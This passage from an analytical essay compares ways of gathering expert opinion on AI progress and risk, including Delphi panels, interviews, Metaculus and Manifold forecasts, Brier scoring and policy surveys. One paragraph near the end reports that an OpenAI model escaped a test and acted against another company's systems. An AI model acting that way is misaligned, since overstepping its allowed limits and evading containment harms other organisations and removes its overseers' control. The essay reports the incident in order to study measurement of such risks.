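| 2 | A | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | A | 35% | 28% |
| 4 | A | 27% | 28% |
| 5 | B | 25% | 25.5% |
| 6 | B | 75% | 30% |
| 7 | B | 25.5% | 25.5% |

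After five minutes of discussion, the range of estimates in group A had narrowed from eight points to one. Expert 6 probably had a good reason to change their estimate, since 75% is a very odd answer for an easy task and may have come from a misreading. But the numbers would be the same if Expert 6 had simply given in to two colleagues.

The two groups' estimates diverged on the harder tasks. Group A concluded that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve difficult problems would help them a lot. Group B gave lower estimates because it decided that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles. Both arguments are reasonable, and each might have persuaded some people in the other group. The division into groups therefore probably affected the result, and with only one group, Murray and colleagues would have seen a narrower range and less of the disagreement.

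Feedback doesn't necessarily make estimates worse. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that in twelve studies it was more accurate than combining the separate answers of people who had not interacted, and in two it was less accurate. Most such experiments use questions with known answers, though, and some use students instead of experts. Nobody can check the answers for AI risks, so it makes sense to publish the estimates from before and after the discussion, as Murray and colleagues did for the workshop.

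### Interviews

In 2021, Sam Clarke and two colleagues surveyed prominent researchers in AI safety and governance about which routes to an AI-caused existential catastrophe were most likely. They first tested a draft in about ten calls, in which testers filled it in while thinking aloud. The testers were good at finding flaws but less good at fixing them, and sometimes one suggested a change that the next wanted to undo.

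Most of the questions asked for probabilities, because these are easy to summarise. Clarke later thought this had been a mistake for some questions, because they relied on vague concepts. Respondents could interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing, and the team would average their answers as if they had all interpreted it the same way. Several respondents pointed out that the five scenarios in the survey overlapped. Others disagreed with, or didn't understand, the team's distinction between "general" and "specific" arguments for working on AI risk.

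Clarke doubted that the usual remedy for vague questions, a sharper definition, was always available. For many of these concepts, researchers had not yet found a way of dividing up the subject that most of them would accept, so an exact question would have forced respondents to use categories they rejected. Clarke recommended mixing open and specific questions, and thought the team should have seriously considered interviews or something like a Delphi study. An interviewer can check what a respondent means, and can improve a bad question after two conversations, whereas a survey may collect everyone's answers before the problem is found. With a small group of experts, interviews might take less time overall, because the questions need less polishing beforehand. A survey specialist who read this advice warned that open questions tire respondents and drive some away, and suggested doing the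 interviews as a separate study.

Severin Field, who ran the 2025 survey on disagreement about catastrophic risks, has since used interviews to study the automation of AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

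That would be 80% of researchers if the 25 were a random sample, with a margin of error from about 61% to 91%. But Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching for papers on the topic, eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They also sought people who disagreed, which helps, but people with no interest in the topic had little reason to accept. If everyone who was invited but didn't take part disagreed, 11% of those invited would agree. The result shows that the worry is common among people who have thought about the subject, including some at the companies doing the work. Field and colleagues don't claim that it shows a consensus.

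Field identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted each person's position into categories, so the counts also depend on those choices. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for internal use. Later in the paper, half of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep them internal. The two figures may refer to slightly different claims, but a reader can't easily tell.

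Interviewers defined terms for participants when they first came up. They deliberately defined automated AI research broadly, as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading AI models, to avoid steering participants towards one scenario. Coding assistants arguably already met that definition, so the 20 may not all have been worried about the same thing.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the totals. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for machines. Respondents asked when AI will automate research could therefore give dates far apart because some are thinking of ideas and others of execution. One participant saw a similar problem with "red lines", the limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled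 it becomes" from the danger itself. Researchers could now ask a larger sample about ideas and execution in separate questions.

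## Forecasting platforms, and which forecasts have proved accurate

Much of the attraction of a forecasting platform is that participants find out whether their estimates were right, which panellists in a Delphi study seldom do. Researchers have also begun to score the forecasts from surveys and panels, and can now compare some of them.

### How the platforms work

On Metaculus, each question has a page with background, resolution criteria and a comment thread. Registered users can give a probability or, for a date or quantity, a probability distribution over the possible answers, and can change their forecast at any time until the question closes. The site combines the forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Good Judgment Open works similarly, mostly for geopolitical questions, and the company behind it picks some of its superforecasters from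 the most accurate users.

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and one who said 1% gets 0.98, which is only slightly worse. Under the logarithmic rule, the second forecaster's penalty is twice the first's.

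Updating makes scoring harder, because people who answer late know more. Metaculus therefore scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, and also takes a snapshot soon after it opens. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a Metaculus question about famous mathematical problems, closes in 2070, and its snapshot came three days after it opened.

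In prediction markets, the price of a share serves as the forecast. A share pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a trader who believes in a 40% chance and sees a price of 0.27 expects to gain 0.13 per share. Buying pushes the price up until traders no longer think shares are cheap. Manifold uses play money. In real-money markets, prices on questions about the distant future can be distorted because traders could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a share certain to pay $1 in 20 years is worth only $0.46 today, unless the market pays interest too.

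Users also spend a lot of time working out what the questions mean. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which covered the period to the end of 2025, one trader thought only the 2025 exam would count, but another pointed out that the conversation behind the market had allowed any exam from 2022 on. Metaculus has a council for ambiguous or disputed cases, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI. Some forecasters don't find the criteria even when they are a click away. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked where to look them up for a question about an AI-made song, because their estimate ran "from like 80% to 5%" depending on the rules.

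Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that platforms cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that disputes over criteria spoil many of them. Markets have also been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund everyone if the condition isn't met. This is a serious gap for policymakers, who usually want to know what would happen if they took a particular action.

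### A question about general AI

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a question on when "the first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single unified system has to do four things, each of which at least some people can do:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio, and have instructions to ask difficult questions
- answer exam questions well across many fields
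- solve programming problems like those in job interviews
- assemble a model car from written instructions, with a suitable robot body

In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters and a median date of April 2030. They gave a 25% chance of this happening by October 2026. In the most recent copy available, which Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026, about 1,800 people had answered and the median was September 2032.

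The forecast date moved 29 months later during a year in which AI progressed faster than most people expected. Perhaps users reread the criteria. A company could build a system that does the work of most lawyers and programmers and still have no reason to connect it to a robot that builds model cars, or to run a two-hour test with hostile judges. The question would then stay open long after many people had begun calling the system AGI.

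The criteria can also be too easy. A system might pass all four tests without being able to learn an ordinary job over several months. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of that at 76%, but only seven people had traded, and the market's outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

LEAP's median expert gives 2050 for AGI, 18 years after the Metaculus date. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions rather than from greater enthusiasm about AI on Metaculus, because LEAP's version requires a system to beat top professionals at 90% of non-physical work at a limited cost, and then to win a vote. XPT used a different criterion, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

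A forecast without criteria can't be scored. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this is the only one of the nine without a definition. Benaich grades his own predictions strictly, requiring a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. He counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He will have to define AGI before he can grade "AGI 2027" next autumn.

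### Who takes part

Forecasting platforms don't invite specific people, so they have no response rate. A question's page gives the number of forecasters but not their jobs, and a reader can't tell how many of the 1,800 work on AI. The number is also a running total, so it includes people who may not have looked at the question for years. Still, 1,800 is slightly more than the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's question about HLMI, and the forecasters weren't paid to read the criteria.

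Long criteria evidently don't put off people who pick their own questions. The topic and the time a question has been open probably matter more than its wording. A strict Metaculus question about an AI "operating independently" had 17 forecasters in June 2026, while a simpler one by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, had 230 in November 2025. But the simpler question had been open for five years and the stricter one for less than two, and the question about general AI has drawn far more people than either. Copies on other sites don't draw as many people. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the Metaculus criteria and had 23 traders.

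Some participants in forecasting contests are now AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a startup's AI came third, behind two people, in a recent round of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. By November Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, judged that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Their participation improves the forecasts, but someone who wants to know what experts think about AI should check whether people or AI systems produced a given forecast.

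### One proof and five questions

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, having found the proof with the company's AI. Several groups of forecasters had been asked about this kind of event, each in different words.

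Besides the two Metaculus questions, Manifold had *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, whose title gives the year as 2028 although trading closes at the end of 2027. One trader asked how the question would distinguish an AI that solves a problem alone from a mathematician who uses a computer for one step. A reply excluded proofs like that of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked a long list of cases for human mathematicians. LEAP's question, in its second survey, also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI. ESPAI included a similar milestone in December 2024, and Todd reports the result.

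| Question | People | Forecast | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2025 | 277 experts | 60% by 2040 | Yes, when the Clay Institute reports a solution |
| Metaculus, "operating independently" | 17 | 50% by December 2035 | Doubtful, since a mathematician worked with the AI |
| Metaculus, the "next" problem | 230 | 38% | Yes, if joint work counts |
| Manifold | 117 | 27% by 2027 or 2028 | Depends on who settles it |
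| ESPAI, 2024 | over 1,000 surveyed | 50% by about 2054 | Probably |

If the proof counts, the Brier score of LEAP's median expert is

(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

The median expert did better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored, but experts disagreed a lot. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave more than 81%, which scores less than 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, which scores more than 0.49.

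The question is not formally settled, and its rules may produce odd results. They require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found. If people found it with AI, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expects the road to human understanding of the proof to be "arduous" and defends its "unhurried" evaluation.

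In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP author, explains how he read these rules. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. So he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

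If Mayland's reading is right, the 2027 version will resolve as "no", more than a year after a computer checked the proof. His 2% forecast will then get an almost perfect score of 0.0004, as will a 2% forecast from someone who simply thought AI was bad at mathematics. If the Forecasting Research Institute treats the December statement as a credible report, the question will resolve as "yes" and both will score 0.96. The 2030 version could also go either way. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, and a similar delay would last until about 2033. The median expert gave 20.4% for 2030, which would score 0.04 after a "no" and 0.63 after a "yes".

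### Why early results favour bold forecasters

Scoring "by 2040" questions early also uses a biased sample, because before the deadline they can resolve only as "yes". The sample includes events that have happened but none that won't happen by 2040.

Suppose there are 100 such questions, and 30 of the events will happen by 2040. Ana gives every event a 30% chance, which is right on average, and Ben gives every event a 90% chance. By 2026, 10 of the events have happened.

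| | Ana (30%) | Ben (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 10 questions resolved by 2026 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Score on all 100 questions in 2040 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

In 2026 Ben looks like the better forecaster and Ana looks too cautious, but the final scores put Ana well ahead. The 0.16 for LEAP's median expert has the same flaw, because the second survey's other questions about 2040 are still open. It is fairer to ask each question with several deadlines, as LEAP did, and score each version only when its deadline passes.

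The same thing happens with quantities that mostly go up. If somebody predicts in 2025 that a test score will reach 32% by the end of 2026, a score above 32% can show at any time that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Any check before then will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high.

### The scored record

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, covers the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by then, four of which were about AI. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

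| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', though still poor. The experts also expected more change in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' better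 results on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, rather than from knowing more about AI. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Language models improved much faster after 2022 than people expected, and this affected all four questions about AI. The four questions therefore provide less evidence about forecasting accuracy than four independent questions would.

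Two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters across the 38 questions. Such rules suit many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat continuing the trend. Educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the tournament's participants.

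The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but people who did well on the near-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about the year 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

Todd checked forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His clearest cases come from LEAP, which he joined as a panellist in August 2025.

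- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% in 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most. AI reached 94% in September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above average. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.
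- Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people three hours. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

Todd checked the forecasts in October, so those for December could only have been too low already or still be open. That slightly favours his conclusion, but the misses are far too big for timing to explain. AI beat the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Forecasts that had reached their deadline were also low. Most people expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd chose which forecasts to check, and he has an interest in the subject because he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He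 also reports his own misses, including a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027.

He thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he treated test scores as if they rose by a steady number of points. Going from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects another two points will guess far too low. He also wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

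Forecasters were better at judging how fast AI would affect the rest of the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output and employment by now, and there have been none. So it would be a mistake to move every forecast about AI earlier by the same amount.

Open Philanthropy found a similar split when it checked older Metaculus forecasts from a tournament on AI progress. Overall, it found no sign that the forecasts were miscalibrated. Forecasts of a quantity are calibrated if the true value is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the predicted range. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall result.

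ESPAI's record is mixed. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk in 2023, compared 32 milestones from the 2016 edition with events and found the experts' overall picture "just right". In the 2023 edition, the combined forecasts gave several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, including building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. Both were probably reached early, since models could do three-hour software tasks fairly reliably by April 2026. The forecast for mathematics was much further off, with a median of about 2054 for a milestone reached in 2026. An even chance by 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, but few of the researchers can have thought it likely within two years.

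Even forecasts from this summer were low. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem this year. If the Riemann proof counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. Superforecasters also underestimated AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment reports that their median date in LEAP's fifth survey for AI beating them on the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI has probably matched them already.

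Company leaders' forecasts do well in Todd's account but badly in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions. As of September, only one of the five predictions it had settled was right. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code. The Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true late, while Todd considers how late it was. He estimates that things leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the start of 2025 that a Millennium problem might be a year and a half away. On a strict reading, that was wrong by a few months, but it was far closer than ESPAI's forecast of 2054. Leaders rarely give probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier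 scores for them, and it is easy to grade them generously.

### People or format?

The record doesn't show whether differences in accuracy come from the format or the people, because each format involved different people, questions and dates.

On the mathematics question, LEAP's experts gave at least an even chance by 2040, while ESPAI's researchers put the even chance at about 2054. LEAP pays for careful answers and offers prizes for accuracy, which may have improved its forecasts. But LEAP asked eight months later, after AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. It also counted substantial help from AI, which is a lower bar, and its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as people who have published AI papers. Any of these differences could account for the 14-year gap.

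Another comparison suggests the opposite. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran an open survey on how AI would do that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for a test of computer use was 60%, but the result was 72.6%, and the forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Months later, most of LEAP's paid panellists expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the volunteers had expected for the end of 2025.

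I would guess that this is mostly about people, since someone who answers an optional survey on AI benchmarks probably follows them closely. 

But the two surveys may also have shown respondents different starting figures, which can pull answers up or down, as LEAP's question about work hours suggests.

Comparing people is easier within a single format, because everybody reads the same question. In XPT, experts gave the AI outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. In LEAP, the two groups gave almost identical forecasts on the Millennium problem for 2030, at 20.4% and 20.5%, both well below Mayland's 40%. He had expected them to give more weight to Hassabis's remark, and suspects that the Clay Institute's two-year rule lowered their forecasts. If so, the wording partly explains the low forecasts, and choosing different people would not have raised them much.

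To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly give half the experts and half the superforecasters a short, ESPAI-style form, and give the rest a paid, LEAP-style form with full criteria. Everyone would forecast the same events on the same days, and the researcher would score every answer by the full criteria. Comparing the two forms would show the effect of format, and comparing experts with superforecasters would show the effect of who answers. All the deadlines would have to fall within a year or so to avoid favoring bold forecasters.

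If the true difference between two formats were 0.03 in average Brier score, and the difference on a single question typically varied by 0.2, the study would need about (2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)², or roughly 180, questions to distinguish the true difference from chance. It would need more if the questions were all about AI and the forecasting errors tended to be correlated. XPT's check had 38 questions, four of them about AI.

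## Which formats can support which policy decisions

Officials usually see expert opinion on AI as a line in a speech or a figure in a report, and rarely see the questions the experts answered. They have to judge whether the original survey, statement or forecast supports the claim.

### How officials have used expert opinion

Signed statements are the easiest format to use, because a politician can quote one whole. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in her State of the Union speech. She accurately introduced it as a warning from hundreds of developers, academics and experts, then proposed an international panel of scientists for AI, like the one for climate change. The signers had not asked for a panel, but she presented the idea as her own. Josh Gottheimer was less careful when he cited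 *Pacing the Frontier* in support of mandatory rules.

Forecasts need more care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is meant to give policymakers a common account of the evidence, and it makes no recommendations. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit first requested the report. This edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

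One of these is LEAP's median forecast that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Bengio and colleagues correctly present it as an even chance, but they omit the spread of the panel's answers, so readers can't tell how many panellists expected faster progress. They also call the problems "undergraduate-level", although their technical supplement puts about half at graduate level and another quarter at research level. AI passed the 2030 figure within seven months of publication. The panel gave its honest opinion, but it would be a mistake to plan around the median as if faster progress were unlikely.

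Bengio and colleagues handled a second forecast better. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in two years. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues give both figures and say that the study was a pilot, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on who is asked. They also report that estimates rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The 18% must come from the superforecasters or a mix of the two groups, since the specialists were already at 20%, but the text doesn't specify which.

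The team gives no probability for loss of control, meaning AI systems that nobody can bring back under control except at extreme cost. It says the likelihood is uncertain and that experts disagree, with some finding human extinction plausible and others not. It also describes four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from a standstill to systems that match people at most mental work, and calls all four plausible. This is fair to the evidence, but it doesn't help a government choose which scenarios to prepare for if it can prepare for only one or two.

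### Two surveys for policy readers

On 30 April 2026 two American think tanks each opened a survey of people who work on foreign or security policy.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) emailed a survey to its members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 362 people responded and 237 of them answered every section. They don't report how many people got the email, so the response rate is unknown. Although they describe the respondents as voices from around the world, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Of those who gave an age, 41% were 65 or older.

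The Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* took 10 to 12 minutes. Its main questions used sliders from 0 to 100. One slider, on the state of AI in 2035, ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced systems to dozens. Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents foresee two or three actors and 54% foresee dozens, but these are the shares on each side of the midpoint. A score of 70 could mean about ten actors or a 70% chance of dozens, and the form had no instruction on which to give.

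The 54% also depends on the respondents' ages. Only 32% of those aged 65 or older expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If the oldest group had made up a fifth of the sample and the other two groups two-fifths each, 52% would have expected concentration, reversing the headline result.

Another question had the opposite problem, a precisely defined event but vague answer options. It asked how likely it is that by 2035 a multilateral treaty will be in force that binds its signatories on advanced AI and has a means of verification stronger than voluntary reporting. Respondents had to choose from five options between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and one person's "unlikely" may be 5% and another's 35%. The question could have asked for a percentage without taking respondents any longer to answer.

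In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of its survey, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". The questionnaire, however, asked how each of seven events would affect governance if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, and about as many thought a binding treaty would. Respondents did not compare how likely the events were, so a minister who read only the summary might conclude that experts expect an accident to come before any agreement.

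*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). It had over 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, for which IST offered $150. Of 350 people invited, 111 (32%) completed it, and 87% of those had worked for the US government. The response rate was more than four times the share of listed experts who joined LEAP. But IST recruited through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and people are more likely to help somebody they know. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

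The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains" by 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that this is close to what professional forecasters predict, and cite a Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 on a stricter definition, so the agreement depends on the choice of forecasters and definition. Some respondents also found the timing questions hard, and 19 of the 111 gave their early, middle and late years in an impossible order.

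Respondents also estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur", which presents a median probability as a share of respondents. 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The press release also says there would be "no way to regain" control, a condition missing from the report's account of the question.

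That condition now matters a great deal. The survey closed on 15 July. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got out of a test and acted against another company's systems, and other developers and testers soon reported similar incidents. On a loose reading of the question, AI had already operated outside human control, so the right answer would be 100%. With the added condition, the event has not happened. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. The survey can serve as a baseline, but a second round would have to settle the wording first. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether respondents had changed their opinions or were reading the question differently.

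IST's press release leads with the finding that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI catastrophe as equal to or above what they would tolerate. The finding combines two questions, one on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, and one on how much such risk society should accept in exchange for leadership in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both. Of these, 45% placed the risk in a higher band than their limit, 16% in the same band, and 39% in a lower one. The reported majority is the first two groups combined, 61% or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of all respondents. Those who chose the same band for both could think the risk is above or below their limit, so the survey doesn't show that a majority think it is above.

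### Whether probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not use probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but no past cases resemble human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. They also argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and that it can't justify restricting people's freedom with a number whose origin nobody can explain.

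They don't think scoring forecasters solves this, because scores can't show who is good at judging very rare events. Suppose the true chance of each of many disasters is 1 in 10,000, and a forecaster says 1%. The forecaster is wrong by a factor of 100, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to their expected Brier score per question, which would be too small to notice among the errors on ordinary questions.

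Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future". A government that rushes a technology or regulates it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, whether or not it writes the guess down. Grace would use a trustworthy model if one existed. Otherwise, she prefers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She also warns that ESPAI's forecasts are rough, and that an urgent, more thorough analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

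Neither side wants a law that depends on the difference between 4% and 6%, but they disagree about whether publishing the number does more good than harm. Grace's best argument is that her surveys disproved the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even though the percentages are shaky. Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is about what happens to a number after it is published, and IST's press release is a good example.

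Forecasting projects such as LEAP respond to the complaint about guesswork by asking exact questions with deadlines and scoring the forecasts. This works for benchmarks, revenue and cyberattacks, but not yet for extinction, because accuracy on XPT's near-term questions did not show whose long-run estimates to trust.

Other researchers see the disagreement itself as the result. In their foreword to the IST report, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, point to the split over whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. When IST asked whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, 39% of respondents were confident and 39% sceptical. Shanahan and Reiner conclude that the US should build the capacity to test AI systems, since tests could settle the question. Their argument requires only that informed people are divided,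 which a single average would have hidden. A broad survey is good at showing such a division, as long as the use of a slider didn't create it.

Bengio and colleagues' team included people from both camps. Kapoor was one of its writers. Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer ESPAI. The team also included Rose Hadshar and Malcolm Murray, who have both worked on collecting expert forecasts. The published text uses probabilities for benchmarks and electricity use but describes loss of control in words, which is roughly the division that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies.

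### Matching formats to decisions

| What a policymaker needs to know | Formats that suit it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a concern is widespread | Survey of a complete list, or a fixed panel that publishes every vote | How large the risk is |
| Whether a risk is large enough to justify a cost | Exact probability questions, put to several groups in more than one format | Which measure would reduce the risk |
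| When a threshold may be crossed | Repeated panel or forecasting platform, with several deadlines | Dates decades away |
| Which measure to adopt | Interviews or a workshop to write the options, then a Delphi study or a vote | Whether experts outside the group agree |

A short question is enough to show **whether a concern is widespread**, but the list of options and the format affect the result. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose three top concerns from 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. IST's respondents also chose three, from a different list, and 72% included the hostile use of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons. The difference between 27% and 72% may come mostly from the lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top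 concerns of Saeri and colleagues' panel but 20th when specialists rated how severe each risk was. An official setting priorities should ask for both rankings and look at the risks that are high on both.

**How large a risk is.** An estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, because what matters is whether it is above or below the point at which a measure pays for itself:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (loss from the disaster × share of the risk that the measure removes)

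Suppose a licensing scheme costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The scheme pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If one group of experts says 3% and another says 0.4%, a gap about as wide as the one in XPT, they disagree about whether to adopt it. If the scheme costs $1 billion, the break-even point is 0.2%, and both groups support it. If it costs $50 billion, the break-even point is 10%, and neither group supports it. A better estimate is worth paying for only in the first case.

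The formula also puts Grace's argument in numbers. A government that rejects the $10 billion scheme as too expensive is betting that the chance is below 2%, or that the scheme wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies again when the loss is human extinction. If the loss is a thousand times larger, the break-even chance falls to 0.002%, far below anything experts can reliably tell apart from zero, so almost any measure passes. The calculation is therefore most useful for large but limited disasters. It also assumes that answers don't depend much on the format, so the same question should be asked both as a percentage and as "1 in X".

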